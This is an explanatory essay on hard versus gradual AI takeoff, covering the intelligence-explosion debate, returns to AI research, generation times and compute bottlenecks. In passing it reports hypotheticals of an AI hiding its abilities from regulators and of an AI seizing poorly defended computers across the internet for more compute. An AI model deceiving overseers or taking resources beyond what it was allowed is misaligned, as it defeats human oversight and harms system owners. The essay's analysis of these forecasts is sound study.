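# Hard AI takeoff and steady medical progress: what each forecast assumes, and whether to keep them apart

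## What hard takeoff and steady progress mean

Technology forecasts tend to start from one of two assumptions. One is steady progress, in which medicine and technology keep improving at about the rate of recent decades. The other is that artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn to do the research that makes better AI, improve very quickly, and then do decades or centuries' worth of science in months or years. This second assumption depends on a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from about as capable as a person to far more capable than any person within hours to months.

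The two differ in more than speed. Suppose someone who is 40 today wants to know how long they can expect to live.

A demographer who assumes steady progress estimates the age a person will live to by taking the death rate at each age, assuming those rates will keep falling about as fast as they have been, and calculating the chance of surviving each further year. In a rich country, the result is somewhere in the eighties, give or take some years. A good new cancer drug raises it a little. Some optimists expect medicine to reach longevity escape velocity, the point at which it adds at least a year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year, but they too usually base their forecasts on a rate of improvement.

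Someone who expects a hard takeoff can only forecast their lifespan conditionally. If the takeoff comes when they are 50, and the resulting AI can turn its ability into working treatments, then today's death rates have little bearing on the rest of their life, which might last centuries. If the AI instead kills everyone, as some of the people who take hard takeoff most seriously expect, they die at 50. If no takeoff comes, the forecast is back in the eighties. Mortality tables contain no information about which of these will happen, so the evidence has to come from how AI research works, how fast laboratories and factories can move, and what physics allows.

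### The terms

Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that makes better AI systems, which then do that research better. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008), a blog post by the AI theorist who did most to spread the phrase, compares this loop to an investor who uses the returns from a bond to buy more bonds. The comparison is fair, and it also shows that recursive self-improvement does not always amount to an intelligence explosion, since a savings account at one per cent reinvests its returns too. In an intelligence explosion, self-improvement is strong enough that each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before.

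Soft takeoff, like hard takeoff, is the transition from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI, but it takes years or decades. When people use the terms carefully, "fast" and "slow" takeoff mean the same as "hard" and "soft" takeoff.

The *AI Takeoff* entry on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this debate took place, describes a hard takeoff as fast, abrupt and local. Any of these three properties can hold without the others.

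Speed is time on the clock between two levels of ability.

Continuity concerns whether ability jumps. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, measures a jump in years of earlier progress. If a new system brings as much progress at once as fifteen years at the old pace would have, the jump is fifteen years. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, is roughly human-level AI.) Large jumps are rare in the history of technology, and AI Impacts found none of the arguments for expecting one in AI convincing, though it treats the question as open. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses guns as an example of ordinary, gradual progress. Early guns were worse than crossbows in several respects and improved one invention at a time. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because a chain reaction does not occur until many separate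 breakthroughs are in place.

Progress without a sudden jump can still be extremely fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that in researcher Tom Davidson's model of a gradual takeoff, it takes about three years to go from AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. A jump can also be followed by stagnation, if one insight lifts AI to a new level and researchers then make no further progress for a decade. *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) therefore treats the sudden emergence of human-level AI and explosive progress afterwards as two hypotheses, each needing its own argument.

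Locality is whether one system or project pulls ahead of the rest of the world. A takeoff could take a month and still leave twenty companies at about the same level if they all run the same self-improvement loop and copy from each other.

### From Good to Christiano

The argument for a hard takeoff is older than the term. The British mathematician Irving John Good made it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded, in a passage that Gizmodo reprints, that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and that people would never need to invent anything else. The reasoning is hard to fault as far as it goes, but it contains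 no quantities. If each machine is only slightly better than the last and takes twice as long to design, the machines keep improving without an explosion.

Yudkowsky tried to close that gap in *Hard Takeoff*. He argued that a process of improvement that feeds back into itself should either peter out or go "FOOM", his word for a very rapid rise. The returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate to produce a pace that people would find comfortable, and he thought that unlikely. One reader pointed out that the growth rate in his own equation can take any value, with no line between fast and slow. Another noted that Yudkowsky also doubted that any mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff, which seems to leave him unable to rule out a slow one. He answered that someone can fail to predict an asteroid's path and still know that only a small range of paths would hit Earth. That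 answer works only if the range of returns that would produce a comfortable pace is also small, which depends on how AI research behaves, and he had not measured its returns.

The post was part of a debate about self-improving AI that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson held in blog posts over several weeks in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky's central idea was that whatever drove past progress had a part that stayed fixed. Evolution built cats, but the cats did not improve evolution. Scientists built science, but with the same brains that the first farmers had. An AI that can redesign itself has no fixed part, so past growth rates are a poor guide to it.

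Hanson replied that being able to change oneself does not mean knowing which changes are useful. In a real economy, dozens of factors speed each other up while others slow them down, and the result is usually plain exponential growth. His test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team was demonstrating the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. It then lost most of its funding and dispersed without ever becoming dominant. Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, which no small team can supply by itself.

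Hanson also expected fast change, though *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, more or less groups him with those who expected slow change. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's forecast had the world economy doubling every month, or growing about four-thousandfold in a year, whatever the next great invention turned out to be. The two men disagreed most about locality. Hanson thought it very unlikely that a single AI could go from unimportant to stronger than everyone else combined. Their live debate in 2011 was also about locality, with a motion on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would come to dominate more of the world than the first farmers and industrialists did. Yudkowsky did not insist that an AI's rise would take only a week, and wrote that a rise lasting two years would support his argument just as well.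 Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year in which to destroy it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put names to the speeds in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives his bands: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, a fast one minutes to days. (So a takeoff of three months is hard in the usual sense and only moderate in Bostrom's.) His model is a single fraction:

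rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected optimization power to rise steeply after "crossover", the point beyond which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one.

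The guide disputes this argument, using Google as an example. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use. Its engineers spend perhaps 0.5 per cent of their working day searching the web, so the improvement saves them 0.05 per cent of their time. This feedback loop is real but hardly matters. AI would have to supply a far larger share of what goes into AI research before the loop dominated, and Bostrom's chapter gives no estimate of when that would happen.

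In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano moved the argument to the period before that point. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the real thing, so somebody builds it first, and that a slightly worse version of human-level AI would already transform the world. By his test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows just under 3 per cent a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be faster than any growth in world output in economic history. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

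The best evidence against Christiano's view is the human brain. Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans and have similar brains, but only humans build power stations. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for skill at technology, so a large, easy improvement could go unused, whereas AI companies look for every such improvement. Neither he nor Yudkowsky found a way to settle this from the fossil record, and I don't see one either. Yudkowsky also rejected output growth as a test. He argued that regulators can keep useful AI off the market and a deceptive AI can hide its abilities, so output might grow at an ordinary rate until the day of the catastrophe.

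The two sides are closer on what follows human-level AI than the labels suggest. Christiano has described rough agreement among safety researchers that progress would be very fast by then, and the main dispute is about the years before. "Slow" is a misleading word for Christiano's view, as Raemon argues in *‘Slow’ takeoff is a terrible term for ‘maybe even faster takeoff, actually’*. If weaker AI is already speeding up research, human-level AI should arrive sooner, other things equal.

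### The fast scenario, premise by premise

To get from today's AI to centuries of technology within a few years, a forecaster needs roughly this chain:

1. AI can do AI research, with people no longer setting the pace.
2. The returns to that research are high enough for the loop to accelerate. (The usual measure is the returns parameter, r: how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort so far.)
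3. Compute, the computing power used to train AI, run it and do experiments on it, does not hold the loop back.
4. Superior thinking turns quickly into physical technology.
5. A fast way to build things exists. In the most extreme versions this is molecular nanotechnology, proposed machinery that places atoms or molecules one by one.
6. Much valuable technology remains undiscovered and within reach.

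Premises 1 to 3 concern AI itself. Together they imply that superintelligence follows soon after human-level AI. They imply nothing further, so hospitals could still be treating patients as they did the year before. Very capable AI could arrive slowly without these premises, since people might build it themselves over several decades, but the premises are needed for it to arrive quickly.

Premises 4 to 6 matter only for rapid change in the physical world, and someone can accept the first three and reject all of these. The writer Kevin Kelly takes this sort of position, arguing that slower processes would soon hold up faster thought. Yudkowsky's figures depend on the later premises more than his slogan does. Hanson had understood him to predict growth of twenty orders of magnitude (a factor of 10^20) in about a week. Yudkowsky replied that this pace sounded wrong except for the tail end, after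 the AI has nanotechnology. Before that stage, he expected some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude. For the 40-year-old, then, the first three premises add no years of life by themselves, because somebody or something still has to find, test and make the treatment.

It is easy to overestimate the chance that all six premises hold. A forecaster who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends up at 51 per cent for the first three and 26 per cent for all six. Multiplying can also give too low an estimate, because something else can sometimes make up for a failed premise. Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors that improves so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet or rents more. Premise 2 would fail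 on the old hardware, where returns were too low for an explosion, but might hold after the sudden increase in compute.

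## Whether self-improvement speeds up or dies out

A hard takeoff requires each improvement in AI to arrive sooner than the last, and Good's 1965 argument left open whether that would happen.

The philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing assumption in *The Singularity* (2010). His proportionality thesis holds that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a system that is 10 per cent more intelligent than its predecessor can design a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent again, intelligence doubles about every seven generations. Chalmers also described how the thesis could fail. If a 10 per cent gain leads to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the improvements never stop, but they add up to a system only about 21 per cent more intelligent than the original.

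Chalmers defended the thesis with the example of Alan Turing, whose abilities were only somewhat greater than an average person's but who helped design the computer, while the average person designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines. Both objections seem right, so the thesis remains an assumption.

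The thesis also has no clock in it. Seven generations could take seven weeks or seventy years.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restated the problem as one of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much smarter a mind gets by using its intelligence to obtain better algorithms or more computing power. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago in 1942. Physicists write k for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. The AI equivalent of k below 1 is a "fizzle", in which a million copies of a genius achieve only slightly more than one copy. With k just above 1, AI grows at a steady exponential rate, roughly as the world economy does. With k far above 1 and quick reinvestment, the result is an intelligence explosion.

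The reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons took two minutes to double because 0.6 per cent of them emerged after a delay. Had the prompt neutrons alone given the same k, and so the same return, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times faster. *Why AI may not foom*, a 2012 essay on LessWrong, argues that the reactor offers no insight into how long an AI would take to improve itself. The criticism is fair, because physicists could measure the delay between one fission and the next, but nobody had a comparable figure for AI.

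### The evidence from brains

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns comes from human evolution. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Natural selection has no foresight, and its method stayed much the same throughout, yet it produced improvements at a fairly steady rate. An AI that also improved its own search method should make progress at an increasing rate.

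He also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20 per cent of the body's supply. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking for 19 per cent. If more thinking were worth little, evolution would favour saving the energy, and the brain would shrink. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, which suggests that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more valuable.

Some of the gap between people and chimpanzees has little to do with individual brains, though. There are far more people, and they can talk, write and build on what earlier people learned. If the great leap was the ability to accumulate knowledge, it may be a gain that can happen only once. Yudkowsky takes this seriously, but answers that humans may have barely crossed the threshold, since people cannot copy a complete skill from one person to another and AIs perhaps could. *Why AI may not foom* points out that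 hunter-gatherers can't build the machines that make the gap look so large. It also lists things besides mental algorithms that evolution could change, including neuron density and, through cooking, the supply of calories, whereas an AI on fixed hardware can change only its software.

Brain size grew far less than a hundredfold from ape to human, which counts against the idea that every step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. But this history doesn't provide a figure for the returns, as Yudkowsky concedes, and AI research may not resemble the evolution from ape to human.

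### When the doublings get shorter

Recent work gets a number by measuring something narrower than intelligence. Software efficiency, A, is the amount of AI work that a given amount of compute can do. Let R be all the research effort so far, and suppose that

A grows in proportion to R^r

where r is the returns parameter. The condition for acceleration follows in four steps.

1. To double A, total research effort R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). At r = 2 that factor is 1.41, and at r = 0.7 it is 2.69.
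2. Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it.
3. AIs do the research on a fixed amount of compute, so when A doubles, they do twice as much research per month.
4. Time is work divided by speed. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

That factor is below 1 whenever r is above 1. *Why AI may not foom* reaches the same condition without algebra. It sorts possible improvements into tiers, each of which doubles the software's quality. If each tier takes twice as much work as the last, the doubling time stays constant, because the AI has also become twice as fast. If each takes less than twice as much, progress accelerates.

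Here are the results if the first doubling takes 12 months:

| r | Each doubling takes this many times as long as the last | First four doublings, in months | Time to a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 12, 16, 22, 29 | about 53 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |

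At r = 2, the time per doubling shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 41 months, and the curve on a graph approaches a vertical line. At r = 0.7, progress "dies out" only in the sense that each doubling takes longer than the one before.

Crossing r = 1 makes less difference than Yudkowsky's choice between petering out and going "FOOM" suggests. A thousandfold gain takes about 14 years with r at 0.9 and nearly 8 with r at 1.1. During the first few doublings, it would be hard to tell whether r was above or below 1. A hard takeoff would require r to be well above 1.

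The value of r also doesn't determine how long the first doubling takes. *Why AI may not foom* imagines an AI that appears in 2080, after 80 years of research, and does as much research as all the world's AI researchers together. Each year it adds one year's worth of progress to the 80 years' worth already made, so doubling its own quality would take more than half a century. That calculation assumes human researchers added the same amount of quality each year. If they had been doubling efficiency every year, an AI that matched their output would complete its first doubling in only about a year.

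### Measuring r when ideas get harder to find

We can estimate r from its definition. If software efficiency doubled four times while total research effort doubled three times, r was about 1.3.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson conclude from empirical evidence that the feedback from automated AI research could overcome diminishing returns, and that a value of r above 1 is plausible. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, builds a more detailed model on that work, adding the initial speed-up from automation and the distance to the limits of software. Both papers draw heavily on estimates that Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, so they are not independent measurements. Estimates of r may also be too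 high for a loop on fixed compute if they credit researchers with all the progress, because AI companies have been adding both researchers and compute for experiments.

The usual objection to a high r is that ideas get harder to find, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. Thorstad compares this to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked. After a while, even a better fisherman has only the wary fish at the bottom left to catch. His examples include farming, where rich countries raised research spending by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991 while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

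Thorstad's most relevant evidence concerns Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, found that research productivity in the chip industry fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so companies kept up the doublings only by putting in far more labour and capital. Thorstad uses this against Bostrom, who had argued for an explosion by supposing that computers doubled in capacity every 18 months under a roughly constant research effort. Bostrom's argument fails as he stated it, because the effort grew substantially.

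But a loop can still accelerate despite an eighteenfold fall in research productivity. Chips went through about 21 doublings in those 43 years. If the eighteenfold rise in effort was spread evenly, each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. The loop slows down only when each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the one before. If total research effort grew as fast as yearly effort did, the chip industry's r was about 5.

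That 5 shouldn't be applied to AI, because it describes hardware, whose improvements have to wait for new factories, and because twice as many transistors need not mean twice as much useful research. But it does show that returns can diminish for decades and still be high enough for acceleration, so we can conclude very little from "ideas are getting harder to find" without knowing how much harder.

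### How long one trip round the loop takes

The calculation above treats improvement as continuous, as if each improvement immediately helped produce the next. In practice, a new system has to go through design, training and testing before it can do any research. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. He compares the process to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. When they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, so the howl sounds continuous. The steps in AI development can last months or years.

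Ord starts from the usual equation for growth, in which the rate of change of A is proportional to A raised to some power:

dA/dt = k × A^p

The exponent p is 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how well researchers work in parallel (1 if twice as many do twice as much, less if they duplicate each other's work) and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Ord calls this exponent r, but it is different from the returns parameter, which is λ/β. Both pass 1 when λ equals β.

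In this family of equations, all growth faster than exponential ends in a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that this result depends on the choice of equation. If the rate of change is A × log(A) instead, A grows as an exponential of an exponential, which eventually exceeds every ordinary exponential but is finite on every date.

Few equations behave like this when improvement is continuous, but it becomes normal once each trip round the loop takes time. If every trip takes three months, the AI can complete only finitely many before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total can't reach infinity, however large the improvements. A vertical asymptote needs infinitely many trips in a finite time, so the time per trip has to approach zero fast enough for the sum to be finite. Trips of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on shorten too slowly, because that series has no finite sum.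 Trips of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to two years. If the trips shorten fast enough, even adding the same fixed amount each time, however small, produces the asymptote.

An early example is a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AIs do the research behind Moore's law and run on the chips they design. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one, the one after that takes half a year, and the series ends after four years. The model assumes that ideas don't get any harder to find.

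Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools, in seconds. But the scaffold is a small part of the system, and the gains from changing it alone would soon run out. Designing a better way to train a model takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades. Eth and Davidson note that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so both could keep getting faster. That would shorten generation times a good deal but not to zero, and Ord does not read them as claiming otherwise.

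If each trip around the loop in the earlier r = 2 example brings one doubling and takes at least three months, the first four doublings take 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and every later one takes three. At month 41, where the original example had its asymptote, efficiency has grown 128-fold. The thousandfold gain comes after 49 months instead of 40, and the millionfold gain after 79 months instead of 41. A three-month minimum therefore keeps efficiency finite but delays the thousandfold gain by only nine months. A twelve-month minimum would remove the acceleration altogether, because every doubling would take twelve months.

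(If the AIs did useful research throughout each three-month trip, later trips would bring more than one doubling. Growth would then stay faster than exponential, still with no asymptote.)

Ord thinks growth could plausibly speed up while automation shortens the self-improvement loop, settle into a much faster exponential once the loop can't get any shorter, and then flatten as AI approaches some limit. The lack of a vertical asymptote doesn't reassure him, because even if AI only made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

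### Thorstad's other objections

Thorstad attacks the "singularity hypothesis," the strong claim that AI's intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. He thinks such a claim starts out improbable and needs correspondingly strong evidence. In Bostrom's model, for instance, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level at 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad compares such curves to a 1960 model that predicted an infinite human population by 2026. The United Nations instead projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion.

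Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. A curve with an asymptote is useful even if it fits only part of the way, and ability could still grow over a very large range in a short time. Yudkowsky had answered arguments for a low starting probability a decade earlier. Such arguments rest on past cases, and people who pick different cases (farming, Moore's law, failed prophecies of a new world) get different answers. This reply weakens Thorstad's presumption against an explosion, but it isn't evidence that one will happen.

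Bottlenecks are a more specific worry. If nine-tenths of a process becomes almost instantaneous and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad suspects that some algorithms are already close to the best possible, and that energy, materials and factories will hold back hardware. The next section covers the limits from computing power. For software, his arithmetic is sound, but a tenfold speedup would still allow Ord's decade of progress a year. A tenfold limit rules out the singularity hypothesis as Thorstad defines it, but is much less damaging to a forecast of very rapid change.

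Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) looked at chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil. In each field, computing power rose exponentially but performance rose only linearly. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

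Whether self-improvement seems to speed up or die out depends partly on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chess players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, and Ord points out that Elo is a logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of winning. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is obviously the correct one for intelligence.

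The loop in software efficiency also partly avoids the problem. Doubling efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, even if each is no smarter. Ord calls the result a labour explosion. It isn't obviously enough for superintelligence, since a million copies of a mediocre mathematician might never find the proof that one great mathematician would. Thorstad's point is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that plentiful AI labour leads to superintelligence than to the claim that AI research will speed up.

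Even a good measurement of r would leave the later course of the loop uncertain. Suppose r is 2 for four doublings, which take 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and then the easy improvements run out and r drops to 0.7. The next three doublings take about 12, 16 and 21 months. An observer who measured r during the first two years would have forecast an explosion. Ord argues more generally that returns over a limited stretch can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on the whole path.

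### A sharp takeoff without the loop

All of this assumes that turning human-level AI into superintelligence takes a great deal of research, which AIs then speed up. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, rejects that assumption in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects superintelligence to come from a learning algorithm that is yet to be discovered and is closer to the human brain's, not from the large language models behind today's chatbots. Once that algorithm does anything that looks like a step towards general intelligence, he guesses that reaching superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. He estimates that this would take between zero and two calendar years, with zero possible because a single training run might cross the whole gap.

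Byrnes reads the scenario *AI 2027* as needing millions of person-years to cross the same gap. In that scenario, the research is very hard and AIs do a huge and growing amount of it. In Byrnes's scenario, the research is easy, so the takeoff is sharp even if the amount of effort never rises. AI systems could still improve themselves near the end, but that would only shorten an already short period. Measuring r for language models would provide almost no information about this kind of takeoff.

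His main evidence is the human brain. The instructions for building one fit inside the genome, and essentially the same design learned to farm, do science and build rockets without anyone re-engineering it for each task. He argues that an algorithm that can do this must exist and be fairly simple. He also thinks the new kind of AI would look unimpressive until late in its development. Language models became useful quickly by imitating human text, whereas a brain-like system would have to work out most things for itself. He compares it to AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled person takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that takes little more.

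Christiano's point that AI companies look for every large improvement applies here too. Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs rarely go unused for years, though he gives exceptions such as wheels on suitcases. He also argues that anyone who expects a gradual takeoff has to name an obstacle that would let the new AI do impressive work but keep it below superintelligence throughout hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one.

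Slow feedback is one thing that could limit how fast an AI improves. A program learning a board game finds out at once whether it won, and it can play millions of games in a short time. Running a company or developing a scientific theory gives slow and ambiguous results, so an AI that learns from experience might need years to learn them, whatever its algorithm. Byrnes expects training up to adult human level to take perhaps a couple of weeks, but he is estimating the speed of an algorithm that nobody has found. His figure of 0 to 30 person-years has the same weakness, because it is a guess from one example, the brain, and he says himself that nobody knows how the human cortex works.

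## Whether computing power limits AI self-improvement

The argument for accelerating self-improvement assumes that when software becomes twice as efficient, AIs do twice as much research on the same computers. That would be true if research consisted only of thinking. But AI researchers usually can't tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method is any good. They have to train a model with it and measure the result, which takes compute.

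Suppose a company has 10,000 chips for experiments and 1,000 researchers, or ten chips per researcher. If it adds a million AI researchers, about a hundred of them share each chip. They can think hard about which experiments to try, but they spend most of their time waiting to run them. The AI researchers also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for experiments. Some of the work also has to happen in order, because one result determines what to try next. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) points out that the usual equations ignore this need for sequential work, so with enough researchers they allow any amount of progress in five minutes.

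*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent. Experiments here include any training that did not directly shape a public product. Such heavy use doesn't show that experiments are irreplaceable, since companies also buy a lot of whatever is cheap.

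### How well thinking can replace compute

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a company changes its ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, and the company uses 2 per cent more compute per researcher in response, σ is 2. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements, like lorries and drivers, if it is below 1.

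The standard production function with a constant elasticity, giving both inputs equal weight, is

F = [(K^s + L^s) / 2]^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is compute for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI) and F is the effective research effort they produce together. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, but F approaches the square root of K × L as σ approaches 1.

If compute (K) and labour (L) both start at 1, research (F) also starts at 1. When σ = 0.5, s is −1, and multiplying labour by 1,000 while compute stays fixed gives F = 2 / (1 + 0.001), which almost exactly doubles research. When σ = 2, s is one half, and the same increase in labour gives F = [(1 + 31.6) / 2]^2, or about 266 times as much research.

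| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 266 | none |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive what each case means for the self-improvement loop when the number of chips is fixed. If σ is above 1, lasting acceleration requires only that the returns parameter r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to be higher, because AI adds to only one of the two inputs. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share of research spending at about two-thirds, which cuts the effective returns to a third and brings all their central estimates below 1.

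If σ is below 1, no value of r is enough to make acceleration last. It could last only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, and in that case a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible.

These conditions apply to the long run, and research can speed up a lot before the ceiling matters. At σ = 0.83, a thousandfold increase in labour still makes research ten times faster.

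### What AI companies bought

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how companies responded to changing prices. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering headcount, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute behind each company's models. They analysed the data in two ways.

One analysis treats raw compute as the input. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of spending. Buyers behave this way when they can replace a more expensive input with a cheaper one. The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so the two look like strong substitutes.

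The other analysis assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of compute was getting cheaper. Wages fell as a share of spending in this analysis too, but here the companies were spending more on the input that had become more expensive, as they would if they couldn't do without it. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

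The data can't show which analysis is right. Whitfill and Wu's only source for research compute was a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. A wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true one stayed constant. But a constant ratio also means that each company could run the same number of frontier-sized experiments every year, so in the second analysis they are estimating the importance of something that never changes in their data. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with the 90 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues cite, although the two figures are probably based on different definitions of research compute.

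The first estimate isn't secure either. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but when they calculated compute prices another way, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. That is below 1, the threshold that determines whether there is a ceiling, but with a standard error of 0.10, the true value could easily be above 1.

### Getting more from the same chips

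Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, took its value for σ from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. Epoch argued that complementarity this strong would stop a software explosion before efficiency had improved even tenfold. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson replied that, by his calculation, a σ of 0.7 would limit progress to about six times today's pace, however many superintelligent researchers worked on the problem. He finds any limit below ten times implausible.

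He argues that researchers with almost unlimited thinking time could run smaller experiments and extrapolate from them, choose and design each experiment better, stop failing ones early, and optimise every layer of the software. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a smaller experiment. The economic data also cover only about twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an explosion would change it by many powers of ten, and they measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them better. When Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers what would happen if all their colleagues were as good as the best, the median guess was that AI would progress six times faster.

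Davidson also argues that the supply of experiments can grow even if the supply of chips doesn't. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. Labour and experiments then grow together, and the limit rises as the software improves.

This doesn't help if the experiments that matter are the near-frontier ones, because the frontier moves too. Davidson replies that for a decade the world has had room for fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, because training runs grew much faster than the supply of AI compute, yet software progress did not slow down. I think this is better evidence than either of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, but it comes from a period when the number of researchers and smaller experiments was growing quickly. It shows that small experiments were informative enough to sustain progress then, but they may not remain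 so.

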